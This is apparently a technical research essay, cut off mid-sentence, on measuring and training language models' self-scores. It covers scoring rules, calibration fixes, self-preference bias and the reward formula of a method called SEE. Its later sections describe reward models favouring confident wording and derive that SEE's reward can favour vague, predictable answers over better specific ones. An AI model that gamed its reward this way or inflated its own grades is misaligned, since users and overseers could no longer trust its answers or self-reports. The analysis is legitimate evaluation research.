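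If a forecast puts all its probability on one grade, the formula reduces to the absolute difference between that grade and the actual one, divided by $K-1$. On a scale from 0 to 9, the average RPS of single-digit self-scores is therefore the mean absolute error divided by 9. In the ten-answer example, this average is 0.14 for the constant predictor and 0.22 for the model whose forecasts are two points too low.

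A third model could state the same distribution for every answer, matching how often each grade occurred among the ten answers, with 30% for an 8, 30% for a 7, and so on. It would be perfectly calibrated over those answers but unable to tell a good answer from a bad one. Its RPS would be 0.11, better than that of either other model. RPS improves with both calibration and discrimination, so a low value doesn't show which of the two a model has.

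The RPS can give a worse score to the forecast that puts more probability on the correct grade. Suppose the true grade is the middle one of three. A forecast of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 gets an RPS of 0.09, while a forecast of 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05 gets 0.10. Galdran sees this preference for symmetry as a flaw and proposes an alternative, which averages the absolute cumulative differences and squares the result. The alternative reverses this comparison and did slightly better in his experiments, but unlike the RPS, it is not a proper scoring rule. If all three grades are equally likely, a forecast of one third for each gets an expected penalty of 0.20, while a forecast that puts all the probability on the middle grade gets 0.17. A model trained on the alternative could therefore score better by understating its uncertainty.

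Anyone with access to the model's token probabilities could calculate the RPS of its self-scores without changing what the model writes. Zhang and colleagues use these probabilities for a cruder test, in which they count how often the judge's digit is among the model's five most probable. Their test doesn't account for how probable the judge's digit was or how far the other digits were from it.

### Are the steps equal?

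Mean absolute error, kappa and the average judge score all treat the step from 3 to 4 as equal to the step from 7 to 8, although the two steps may not reflect equal differences in quality.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams and questionnaires, gives a way to describe this. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) models a judge's integer score as a band on a continuous scale of quality. *AGORA* (2026) uses the same kind of model to combine several judges. The probability that judge $j$ gives answer $i$ a score of at least $k$ is

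$$P(Y_{ij} \ge k) = \sigma(\alpha_j\theta_i - \beta_{j,k})$$

where $\theta_i$ is the quality of the answer, $\alpha_j$ is how sharply the judge's scores respond to quality, and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a probability. The thresholds $\beta_{j,k}$ have to increase with $k$, but the distances between them can vary, and each judge has its own set. One judge might give an 8 to everything from decent to excellent, while another splits the same range between 6, 7, 8 and 9.

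If the steps on a rating scale are uneven, average scores can rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose one system gets two 6s, averaging 6, and another gets a 3 and an 8, averaging 5.5. If the difference in quality between a 6 and an 8 is twice as large as between other scores two points apart, the 8 should count as a 10, and the second system comes out ahead with an average of 6.5. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that treating ordered scores as evenly spaced leads to systematic reversals like this, which more data cannot correct.

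The scale in Zhang and colleagues' experiment is questionable because the doubled HelpSteer2 labels are all even and stop at 8, while the scale runs to 9. An answer with the highest possible human rating therefore gets 8/9, or 0.89, when they convert quality to a scale from 0 to 1. If GPT-5.4 tends towards the even numbers in its examples, a one-point gap may reflect that tendency more than the quality of the answer. Multiplying the original labels by 2.25 instead of 2 would at least have made them span the full scale.

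Some comparisons don't depend on the spacing. Rank correlation uses only the order of the scores, so changing the distances between ratings doesn't affect it. And if one model's self-score always lies between the judge score and another model's self-score, the first model is closer to the judge under any spacing. The spacing can change the result when one model predicts better at the top of the scale and the other at the bottom, or when one predicts too high and the other too low.

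### The agreement score

Zhang and colleagues use the word "calibration" for their main measure of self-scores. For one response, it is

$$\left(1 - \frac{\text{MAE}}{9}\right)^2$$

where MAE is the mean absolute gap over the five attributes. They calculate this for each response and then average over responses. "Agreement score" is a better name, because the formula measures closeness and none of the other three properties.

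The ten answers show the difference when scored on one attribute instead of five. The constant predictor misses five answers by one point and gets 0.79 for each, and it predicts three exactly and gets 1 for each. It gets 0.44 for the answer that the judge scored 4 and 0.20 for the one the judge scored 2, so its average is 0.76. The model with the perfect ranking misses every answer by two points and gets 0.60 each time. The constant predictor therefore gets the higher agreement score, although its self-scores contain no information about the answers.

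The agreement score doesn't measure bias either. The average judge score is 6.3, so always predicting 6.3 would be unbiased if the model could write fractions, but it would score only 0.72. Always predicting 7 is biased by 0.7 points and scores 0.76. Always predicting 6, the least biased whole number, scores only 0.71. Predicting 7 does best of the three because these judge scores are skewed and the agreement score rewards closeness, which favours the median.

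The square also makes the first few points of error lower the score the most, which matters too when the same formula is used as a training reward. The score drops by 0.21 when the average gap goes from 0 to 1, but by 0.11 when it goes from 4 to 5. So two models with the same mean absolute error can get different agreement scores. For example, with a mean absolute error of 1 on one attribute, a model that misses every answer by one point gets 0.79, while a model that predicts eight answers out of nine exactly and misses the ninth by nine points gets 0.89.

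For the same reason, an agreement score can't be converted exactly into a mean absolute error. Applying the formula to the constant predictor's overall error of 1.3 gives 0.73 instead of the correct 0.76. The conversion does give a lower limit on the error, so an agreement score of 0.70 means that the mean absolute error is at least 1.47 points.

It is also hard to score near the bottom of the scale. A model that wrote random digits from 0 to 9 would average 0.49 on the ten answers, so beating chance is a weak test. Zhang and colleagues compare the untrained model with random guessing rather than with a constant predictor.

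### Five attributes at once

The five self-scores for each answer overlap a great deal, so they are not five separate tests. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness are so closely correlated that a model that misjudges one will usually misjudge the other. For example, the untrained model's false claim about the AK-47 produced a gap of six points on helpfulness and seven on correctness.

The attributes also differ in how hard they are to predict. The table shows the averages and standard deviations that Wang, Dong and colleagues report for the human ratings, doubled to match Zhang and colleagues' scale.

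| Attribute | Average rating | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 5.7 | 2.5 |
| Correctness | 5.9 | 2.5 |
| Coherence | 7.3 | 1.3 |
| Complexity | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Verbosity | 4.0 | 1.5 |

A model that always predicts the average rating has a mean absolute error no larger than the ratings' standard deviation. So on coherence, complexity and verbosity, which make up three-fifths of the agreement score, a constant prediction would miss these ratings by at most about 1.5 points on average. Judge scores for another model's answers will have somewhat different averages and spreads, but if the pattern is similar, a model can get much of its agreement score from attributes that hardly vary.

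Averaging can also hide a serious failure on one attribute. If a model predicts four attributes exactly but overrates the correctness of its answer by five points, the average gap is 1 and the agreement score is 0.79. A model that is off by one point on all five attributes gets the same score. The first model is much worse for someone deciding whether to trust an answer.

Pooling the attributes distorts rank correlation and other correlations in a different way. A model that predicts the five averages from the table for every answer can't distinguish one answer from another. But if a researcher pooled all the attributes, the ordinary correlation between its predictions and the human ratings would be 0.58, only because coherence ratings are usually high and complexity ratings usually low. A correlation meant to measure discrimination has to compare different answers on the same attribute.

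Complexity and verbosity raise a further problem because neither end of their scales is better. A model that discriminates well on verbosity ranks wordier answers above terser ones, whether or not they are better answers. Overrating verbosity also isn't overconfidence, unlike overrating helpfulness. Averaging errors across all the attributes can therefore hide overconfidence, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Before training, the model's self-scores for the rifle answer were on average 4.3 points too high for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, but two points too low for both complexity and verbosity. Averaged over all five attributes, the self-scores were only 1.8 points too high, which understates the model's overconfidence.

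All four properties therefore need a separate measurement for each attribute.

### Repairing the scale afterwards

Closeness and discrimination also differ in how easy they are to fix. Two methods from 2026 correct ordered ratings after a model produces them, without retraining it. Neither was applied to self-scores, but the same corrections could work there, with judge scores replacing human labels.

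*CORDIAL* (Wang, Wang and Halgamuge, 2026) starts from a language model that reads a text and assigns a probability to each level of a scale, such as the star rating of a product review. The paper's main model tended to predict fewer stars than reviewers gave, and sentiment further from neutral than the true sentiment in a set of transcribed video clips. Correcting these directional errors requires moving probability to the neighbouring level, but lowering the model's confidence moves it back towards the overall frequencies of the labels.

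CORDIAL takes the mean $m$ of the model's distribution and, in one of its two forms, centres the corrected distribution on

$$s\,m + d$$

The offset $d$ moves all predictions up or down. The gain $s$ stretches predictions that are too close together or squeezes those too far apart. Three more parameters control how much to soften the original probabilities, how wide the corrected distribution is, and how much weight that distribution gets relative to the overall frequencies. For the model that ranks the ten answers perfectly but predicts two points too low, an offset of 2 and a gain of 1 would correct every prediction.

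CORDIAL has only five parameters, so it needs few labels. On music reviews, fitting it on 20 labels reduced log loss from 1.34 to 0.47, while only softening the probabilities reduced it to 0.69. With 5 to 100 labels, CORDIAL had the lowest log loss of nine methods in 76 of 80 settings. Dirichlet calibration is more flexible and would have 110 parameters for each attribute on a ten-level scale. It overtook CORDIAL on the main model once there were between 500 and 2,000 labels.

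Wang, Wang and Halgamuge also prove that their five-parameter correction can't turn a higher reading into a lower prediction if the original readings are clearly ordered. Their complete method mixes in other calibrators that lack this guarantee, and with 20 labels it reversed some neighbouring levels in up to 10% of fits, compared with 45% to 70% for Dirichlet calibration. They report log loss and RPS but no rank correlation, so their evidence on ranking comes mainly from the proof.

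More direct evidence comes from Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*. They correct the scores of language-model judges to match human ratings, using a classical method from educational testing called quantile matching. A score $j$ becomes

$$g(j) = F_H^{-1}\left(F_J(j)\right)$$

where $F_J$ gives the share of judge scores at or below $j$, and $F_H^{-1}$ finds the human rating with the same share at or below it. If 20% of the judge's scores are 3 or lower and 20% of human ratings are 2 or lower, a 3 becomes a 2. Their version updates the two distributions after each new label. For the model that predicts two points too low, matching its self-scores to the ten judge scores would turn each 6 into an 8, each 5 into a 7, and so on, and every prediction would be exact. The constant predictor's 7s would all turn into the same new number.

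Subasic and colleagues tested 17 correction methods on five datasets, including HelpSteer2, with four judge models and five-point scales. Quantile matching gave a median mean absolute error of 0.53, which is 31% lower than for the raw scores, and raised the share of exact matches by 31%, to 0.55. But across all methods and datasets, the median Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after correction, and Kendall's measure stayed at 0.450. An unchanged correlation is nearly guaranteed for quantile matching, which never reverses two scores, although it can merge neighbouring levels into ties. Some of the other methods could have changed the order, but their medians didn't move either. These results suggest that the corrections brought the scores closer to the human ratings without making the ranking much better or worse, though identical medians don't rule out changes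 on individual datasets.

Quantile matching makes the overall distribution of self-scores match that of judge scores, but this can bias predictions at individual score levels. Suppose self-scores have a correlation of 0.5 with judge scores and the relation is linear. The best predictions then have only half the spread of the judge scores, because uncertain predictions should stay closer to the average. Their mean squared error is 75% of the variance of the judge scores. Stretching them to the full spread raises this to 100%, the same as predicting the average every time. Answers predicted to be two points above average would then be only one point above it on average. Some pull towards the mean is therefore correct when predicting individual grades. Subasic and colleagues treat this pull as a failure that a low mean absolute error can hide, which is right if the aim is to reproduce the spread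 of human ratings.

They also recommend fitting a separate correction for each attribute, since the relation between a judge's scores and human ratings varies by attribute. This doesn't require many labels. Ten times as many labels lowered the error of the methods that fit all their data at once by only 4.3%.

An offset or a compressed scale is therefore easy to correct, unlike weak discrimination. If training brings a model's self-scores closer to the judge's but doesn't improve how well they rank its answers, a small correction table fitted to judge scores might have done the same without any training. Either kind of improvement can raise an agreement score, and Zhang and colleagues don't report a rank correlation that would distinguish the two.

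## Why do models misjudge their own answers when asked?

Zhang and colleagues' second example concerns Anki, a desktop flashcard program. A user writes that the program shuts down whenever they open its browser, which is Anki's window for searching cards. The untrained Qwen3-4B-Base seems to treat this as a web browser. Besides updating and reinstalling Anki, it recommends clearing cookies and disabling browser extensions, which makes little sense for a desktop program. It predicts that its answer will get an 8 for both helpfulness and correctness, but GPT-5.4 gives the answer a 2 for both.

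After SEE, the model lists nine troubleshooting steps, some of them still generic, and predicts a much lower grade.

| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training: self-scores | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Before training: judge scores | 2 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| After SEE: self-scores | 5 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| After SEE: judge scores | 5 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 7 |

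The average gap falls from 2.8 points to 0.8. If the trained model had given its new answer the old self-scores, the gap would have been 2.6, so most of the drop came from the change in self-scores, unlike in the rifle example. But because the answer also changed, this case doesn't show how the trained model would have graded the old one.

The untrained model gave itself the same five scores here as for its answer about the AK-47: 8, 8, 8, 2 and 2. Two cases picked by the researchers can't establish a pattern, but the model may have written a typical-looking score block based on the examples in its prompt, without assessing either answer.

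If the model was assessing its answer, it may have lacked the information needed to recognize that the answer was weak. A model that has never learned what Anki's browser is has no basis for marking down advice about cookies. Or the model may have had the information and still given the answer an 8. One way to check is to ask the same model a more specific question about the answer, such as whether a desktop flashcard program keeps cookies. Zhang and colleagues don't report such a test, so both explanations remain possible. The difference matters in practice because a better prompt might bring out the information, but only if the model already has it.

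### Errors that hide themselves

The gap in knowledge that causes a model's error can also keep the model from detecting it. If a model has wrongly learned that the AK-47 is a bullpup, it will include that claim in its answer and then check the answer against the same false information.

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) supports this with tasks that have known answers. Judges wrongly favoured their own incorrect answers, particularly on questions they were bad at answering.

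In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested for self-preference more carefully than earlier studies, which had measured how often a judge votes for its own answer when the other answer is better. A judge that can't tell the two answers apart will do this half the time by guessing. So they kept the question and the better answer, replaced the judge's bad answer with another model's bad answer, and measured how often the judge voted for that one. They counted only the difference between the two rates as self-preference. The table gives some of their results, where MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and AlpacaEval is a set of open-ended requests.

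| Judge and task | Average probability of voting for its own worse answer | Excess over the vote for another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval | 39.1% | 6.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 22.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 |

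Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained. The results were similar, though noisier, when the researchers limited the other models' answers to those with the same error. So these judges mostly failed to recognize a bad answer, regardless of who had written it.

Some results differ greatly from the average, and on MMLU the bigger models tended to have more remaining self-preference. The judges were mostly small or old by current standards. For the open-ended tasks, a panel of other language models decided which answer was better, so the panel's mistakes affect the results.

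In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found this problem in a setting closer to self-scoring. They trained one model to write mathematical proofs and another, the verifier, to grade them 0, 0.5 or 1. When they asked the proof-writing model to write and analyse a proof in one pass, it tended to claim the proof was correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They don't report how often this happened.

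The verifier had also learned from proofs that mathematicians had scored, so the two models differed in training as well as in role, and comparing them doesn't show that the model needed a separate pass to see its errors. However, each proof writer in this project starts as a copy of the verifier. If the one that overclaimed had started this way, it had probably inherited some ability to find flaws and wasn't applying it to its own work. Shao and colleagues responded by adding a reward for accurate self-grading. After that training, the proofs that the model rated highest among 32 attempts got clearly better grades from the verifier than its average proof did.

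### Writing and grading by the same standards

A model can overrate its own answer even when it has no gap in its knowledge. If it treats long answers with many caveats as good, it will write such answers and rate them highly, while a grader with different standards will rate them lower. Researchers call a judge's tendency to favour its own text "self-preference", whatever the cause.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models favor their own answers to open-ended medical questions. Eight recent models each answered 620 questions that doctors had asked at work. Each model then scored all eight answers to every question from 0 to 5 on five criteria and ranked them, without being told which model had written which answer. For each answer, the researchers compared the judgment of the model that wrote it with the average judgment of the other seven.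 A positive difference means that the model rated its own answer more favorably than the others did.

| Model | Difference in rank (places) | Difference in score (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 |
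| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 |

All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average. But their self-scores were only 0.17 points too high on average, and GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers well below the other models' scores for them. A raw score reflects both any favouritism and the judge's general strictness, and Terra is presumably strict with everyone. Predicting a grade depends on the score rather than the rank, so a model with strong self-preference can still give self-scores that are too low.

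The preference doesn't seem to depend on knowing who wrote each answer. When Ansari and colleagues labelled every answer with its author, the average bias fell only slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same 200 questions. They suggest that models respond to familiar style, formatting or reasoning. However, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that self-preference rises with a model's ability to recognize its own text. The labelling test can't rule out recognition as a cause, because a label would add nothing for a judge that had already recognized its own answer.

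These figures also don't show that the models were wrong about their own answers, because the only reference is the judgments of seven other models, and the planned review by physicians is incomplete. Some self-preference is justified. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but its answers also had the best average rank across the whole panel. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports more generally that stronger models favour their own answers more, and that much of the time those answers are better.

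For this reason, *Play Favorites* (2025) warns against comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with its scores for others' answers unless a separate measure, such as human ratings, accounts for quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) instead subtracts a reference judgment of the same answer from the judge's score. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) used human experts as the reference and did find inflation. When language models graded written feedback for students, they scored their own feedback higher than the experts did and teaching assistants' feedback lower.

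More precise criteria might reduce self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using yes-or-no criteria that a program can check. They measured how often each of 12 judges wrongly passed a failed output, and divided the rate for the judge's own outputs by the rate for unrelated models' outputs. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

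For simple instructions such as avoiding commas, the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio was 20 when it judged whether programs passed tests, though it judged 97% of the tests correctly and so rarely missed a failure. When the researchers grouped the programming problems by how hard they were to judge, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. They conclude that difficulty doesn't explain the bias.

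Shared blind spots could explain it, though. A misunderstanding that breaks a program can also mislead the model when it checks that program, whereas looking for commas requires no knowledge the writer might have lacked. This would produce a high ratio on code and a low one on commas, even if the judge had no bias toward its own work.

Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges as the reference for medical conversations with more subjective criteria. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, they found that GPT-5 overrated itself by about 4.6 points out of 100 and the small Gemma-4B by about 11. The two Llama models had no strong preference for themselves. The size of the bias depends heavily on the model, so one judge's bias is a poor estimate of another's.

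### Training that rewards confidence

Training on human preferences can also increase a model's stated confidence. The reward comes from a reward model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. If the reward model scores confident wording higher, the language model can raise its reward by sounding sure.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models favor answers that state high confidence. They took pairs of good and bad answers from a public benchmark and added a line to each stating a random confidence, either low (0 to 3) or high (7 to 10). When two copies of the same good answer differed only in stated confidence, a reward model called ArmoRM scored the high-confidence copy higher 2,884 times and the low-confidence copy higher 89 times. It also scored the high-confidence copy higher for 87% of the bad answers. When the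 bad answer stated high confidence and the good answer stated low confidence, ArmoRM scored the bad answer higher 59% of the time, compared with 8% when neither stated a confidence.

The bias was weaker in a second model, Tulu-2-DPO-7B, which preferred the confident copy about 60% of the time, whether the answer was good or bad.

It is less clear that ordinary preference training makes calibration worse. Leng and colleagues say that it does, and on one multiple-choice test the trained models mostly stated the highest confidence levels. But in their main results, which cover two models, two prompts and six datasets, expected calibration error (ECE) fell after ordinary preference training in 13 of 24 cases. Part of the reason is that accuracy rose. When Llama3-8B was tested on a set of school maths problems and reasoned before answering, its accuracy rose from 55% before training to 74% after,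 and its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. Those figures imply that its average stated confidence was nearly 100% both before and after training, so its ECE fell because it was right more often, without becoming more cautious.

A comparison between two of their variants gives better evidence. In both, some training prompts asked for a confidence, so the reward model could see the number and reward it. One variant used the original reward model. The other used a version that Leng and colleagues had retrained to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. ECE was lower with the retrained reward model in all 24 cases. With the original one, Llama's stated confidence became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones: when it answered without reasoning first, its AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.52 on all six datasets. (It had been only 0.52 to 0.61 before this training.)

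Preference training can't explain the Anki case, because Qwen3-4B-Base is a base model and has had none. SEE also avoids this incentive, because its judge doesn't receive the self-scores. But most chatbots have had preference training, which may well affect how they grade their own work when a user asks them to.

### Not knowing the grader

A model can assess its answer well and still predict the wrong grade, because graders use the same scale differently. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) compared language models' ratings of scientific papers with those of human reviewers. On papers submitted to one machine-learning conference in 2025, Llama-3.3-70B's ratings were on average 1.81 points higher than the humans', while those of GPT-5.4, the judge that Zhang and colleagues use for training, were 0.54 points lower. If Llama had used its own ratings to predict GPT-5.4's, its predictions would have been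 more than two points too high on average, even if both models had ranked the papers in the same order.

Models can be this lenient without any self-preference. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had models judge how relevant passages were to a search query. The passages weren't the models' own answers, but the models still overrated them far more often than they underrated them, relative to human annotators' grades. Most of the errors were mild. The models often called an irrelevant passage somewhat relevant but rarely gave it the top grade.

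Qwen also lacks the rating guidance and reference answers that GPT-5.4 gets. This could explain moderate errors, but it doesn't seem enough to explain the errors on the Anki answer. The untrained model predicted the coherence score exactly but was six points too high on helpfulness and correctness, so shifting all its predictions by the same amount would not have fixed them.

### What a better prompt can do

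Prompting should help most when the model doesn't know the judge's scale. The prompt can include the judge's guidance, a description of what earns each score, and a few answers with the scores the judge gave them.

Criteria reduce self-preference much less. When Ansari and colleagues removed their five criteria and asked only for a ranking by overall quality, the average bias was 1.26 places, about the same as with the criteria.

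Grading in a separate pass may help a model use information it already has. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models stated lower confidence in answers to MMLU questions, and were therefore better calibrated, when the prompt presented the answers as the user's instead of the model's own. The paper's explanation is that a model treats having given an answer as a reason to believe it. This suggests that changing how the prompt presents an answer can reduce some overconfidence. However, an overconfident model can improve both its ECE and its Brier score by lowering its confidence in every answer, so the result doesn't show that the models got better at spotting which answers were wrong.

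Much of the problem also remains when models grade their answers in a separate pass. Ansari and colleagues' models still favoured their own answers when they graded separately and without names.

The evidence on reasoning before grading is mixed. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their stricter comparison, reasoning helped some judges but seemed to increase the bias of the Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort didn't reduce self-preference on simple instructions.

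Fixing other causes requires training. A prompt can ask a preference-trained model to state lower confidence, but if its stated confidence is nearly the same for right and wrong answers, lowering every rating won't help anyone find the errors. To address this, Leng and colleagues had to change the reward used in training.

Missing knowledge is the hardest case because the model can't learn what Anki's browser is from a new prompt or from training on grades, though it could look it up. But training on grades can teach a model which kinds of question it tends to answer badly, so it can predict a low grade without finding the specific mistake. A model that had learned to predict about a 5 whenever it troubleshoots unfamiliar software would have been almost exactly right about the second Anki answer.

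## What does a reward for accurate self-scores teach?

SEE alternates two kinds of training, starting with reinforcement learning. In this phase, a formula combines the model's self-scores and GPT-5.4's judge scores into a single reward. That formula determines what the model can learn about its own grades, and it also creates some incentives that Zhang and colleagues don't mention.

### The formula

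The reward for a response is

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the score block is malformed} \\ 0.7\,q + 0.3\,c & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Quality, $q$, is the average judge score for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, divided by 9. The other term, $c$, is the agreement score over all five attributes.

The false answer about the AK-47 had a quality of 0.41 and an agreement score of 0.39, so it would earn a reward of 0.40. If the model had predicted all five judge scores exactly, the same answer would earn 0.59. The model's correct answer after training would earn 0.92. About three quarters of the increase from 0.40 to 0.92 comes from the better answer, and the rest comes from better agreement.

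The reward also rises more when an answer improves by a point than when a prediction does. Raising one of the three quality scores by a point adds 0.026, while moving one self-score a point closer to the judge's adds at most 0.013.

A block is well-formed only if it gives a whole number from 0 to 9 for every attribute. A malformed block earns −1 and any well-formed response earns at least 0, so an excellent answer with an unreadable block ranks below a terrible answer with a readable one. This puts strong pressure on the model to get the format right, but it also weakens the signal about accuracy. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, and a single −1 makes that much larger. Suppose seven of the eight responses earn between 0.50 and 0.70, with an average of 0.60. If the eighth earns 0.60, the advantages of the best and worst responses differ by 3.3. If the eighth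 is malformed, the advantages of the best and worst of the other seven differ by only 0.4, and all seven are positive. While malformed blocks are common, the model learns mostly about format and little about which self-scores were accurate.

### Why quality alone isn't enough

If the reward contained only the quality term, it would not correct wrong self-scores. The judge never sees the score block, so an answer would earn the same reward whether the model followed it with an 8 or a 2. GRPO would still change the self-scores, because it applies the advantage to every token in the response. If an answer beat the average of its group, the update would make the self-scores written after it more likely. But it would have done the same for any other self-scores after that answer, so these effects cancel out on average. The self-scores would still drift randomly and could change as a side effect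 of updating the weights they share with the answers.

Zhang and colleagues expect the self-scores in this case to drift towards "an uninformative, overconfident constant". The argument above explains why the scores could drift, but not why they would end up too high. The overconfidence would need another cause, such as the base model's existing tendency to write 8s.

They don't report a run without the agreement term. The nearest evidence comes from Damani and colleagues, who trained a model for correctness alone and found that it gave almost complete certainty on every question. But they asked the model for its confidence only when they tested it. A model that writes an unrewarded score block thousands of times during training might behave differently.

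The agreement term gives the model a training signal for its self-scores, but it can also change the answers. Zhang and colleagues describe the quality term as shaping the answer and the agreement term as shaping the self-scores, but GRPO doesn't separate the two because it gives the whole response one number. A model can therefore raise its agreement score either by predicting better or by writing answers whose grades are easier to predict. If it always writes at medium length, for example, it can give itself the same verbosity score every time and usually be close.

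### What the square does

Zhang and colleagues square the agreement to penalise large errors more. They argue that without the square, a model could get most of the reward by predicting close to the judge's average score. Squaring is supposed to push self-scores away from the centre of the scale.

The table compares the penalties for average gaps of one point and four points. Each penalty is the agreement lost, out of a maximum of 1.

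| Agreement formula | One-point gap | Four-point gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − gap/9 (no square) | 0.11 | 0.44 | 4 to 1 |
| (1 − gap/9)², as in SEE | 0.21 | 0.69 | 3.3 to 1 |
| 1 − (gap/9)², squared error | 0.01 | 0.20 | 16 to 1 |

Squaring the agreement raises both penalties, but it raises the smaller one by a larger factor, so large errors matter relatively less than before. To amplify large gaps, the formula would have to square the gap, as in the last row, or raise the agreement to a power below 1. A power of one half would make the larger penalty about 4.5 times the smaller one.

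The square does discourage middling guesses, but for the opposite reason to the one given. Suppose a judge is equally likely to give an answer 2 on every attribute or 8 on every attribute. A model that predicts 5 throughout is always three points off and gets an agreement score of 0.44. Predicting 2 scores 1 half the time and 0.11 the other half, an average of 0.56, and predicting 8 gives the same average. Without the square, all three predictions would average 0.67. Under squared error, 5 would be the best prediction.

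This happens because the average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance:

$$\mathbb{E}[u^2] = (\mathbb{E}[u])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(u)$$

where $u$ is the agreement before squaring. Of two predictions with the same average gap, the one whose gap varies more earns more. A bold guess that is sometimes exact and sometimes far off therefore beats a cautious one that is always moderately wrong. The formula gets the model to commit to a likely value by forgiving the occasional large miss.

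That may not be an improvement. Suppose the model writes 8 whenever the grade is equally likely to be 2 or 8. The judge's grades for those answers average 5, so the self-scores are three points too high on average, and a reader who sees the 8 can't tell that the answer had an even chance of getting a 2.

The effect is also much weaker when the attributes' scores don't all rise or fall together, because the formula averages the gaps before squaring. The next table assumes that the uncertain attributes will either all get a 2 or all get an 8, and that the model predicts the others exactly.

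| Uncertain attributes | Agreement if predicting 5 | Agreement if predicting all 2s or all 8s | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.444 | 0.556 | 0.111 |
| Helpfulness and correctness | 0.751 | 0.769 | 0.018 |
| Correctness only | 0.871 | 0.876 | 0.004 |

The middle row is probably the most realistic, since helpfulness and correctness usually rise and fall together while coherence varies much less. With the weight of 0.3 applied, the advantage of committing to a value is about 0.005, a fifth of what the model would gain by raising one quality score by one point. When the likely grades form a single cluster, the square may not change the best prediction. In the earlier ten-score example, where most of the probability is on 6, 7 and 8, the best self-score is 7 with or without the square.

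### Predictable answers can beat better ones

RLCR guarantees that the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be correct and report a calibrated confidence in it. This guarantee requires a binary outcome and a bounded proper scoring rule. SEE's reward has neither, so the guarantee does not hold for SEE.

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened and the model is unsure. A vague answer is certain to get a 5 on every attribute. A specific year gets an 8 on every attribute if it is right and a 4 if it is wrong, with equal chance. The specific answer averages 6, one point more than the vague one.

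The vague answer earns

$$0.7 \times \tfrac{5}{9} + 0.3 \times 1 \approx 0.69$$

For the specific answer, the best self-scores are all 4s or all 8s. Either choice is exact half the time and four points off the other half, so the average agreement score is 0.65. The expected reward is

$$0.7 \times \tfrac{6}{9} + 0.3 \times 0.65 \approx 0.66$$

The model earns more with the vague answer. With a spread of two points either side of its average, the specific answer would need to average more than 6.3 to earn the higher reward.

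This result follows from the formula. Zhang and colleagues neither derive it nor report a model that behaves this way. It also depends on all five attributes moving together. If only helpfulness and correctness are uncertain, and the two answers are otherwise equal and equally predictable, the specific answer comes out ahead by only 0.003. It still has to be about 0.94 points better on those two attributes to break even, so the preference for predictability is weaker but remains.

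If the model can tell whether it has the year right, it can predict the 8 or the 4 and loses nothing by being specific. The incentive to play safe is therefore strongest on topics where the model can't judge its own answers, and it should shrink as the model's predictions improve. The quality term alone would favor a gamble between 4 and 8 over a reliable 5, so the agreement term rewards avoiding risk as well as grading honestly. Some users might also prefer the reliable 5.

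A more extreme version of this strategy would be to write a terrible answer on purpose and give it all 0s. The quality weight makes this unattractive. If the judge agreed on every attribute, the response would earn 0.30, whereas the untrained Qwen model already averages about 0.64 on HelpSteer2 prompts.

One could look for the milder effect by training the same model with and without the agreement term, sampling many answers to each prompt, and comparing how much their judge scores vary. If the agreement term reduced this variation without raising the average score, the model would be giving safer answers to increase agreement.

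### Checking the reasons as well as the grade

The reward that Shao and colleagues use for DeepSeekMath-V2 has a similar balance between the work and the self-assessment, but the model has to justify its grade. After each proof, it writes an analysis that lists any flaws and gives a grade on the same scale as the verifier, the model that scores its proofs. A grade of 1 means complete and rigorous, 0.5 means sound with minor errors or omissions, and 0 means fatally flawed. The reward is

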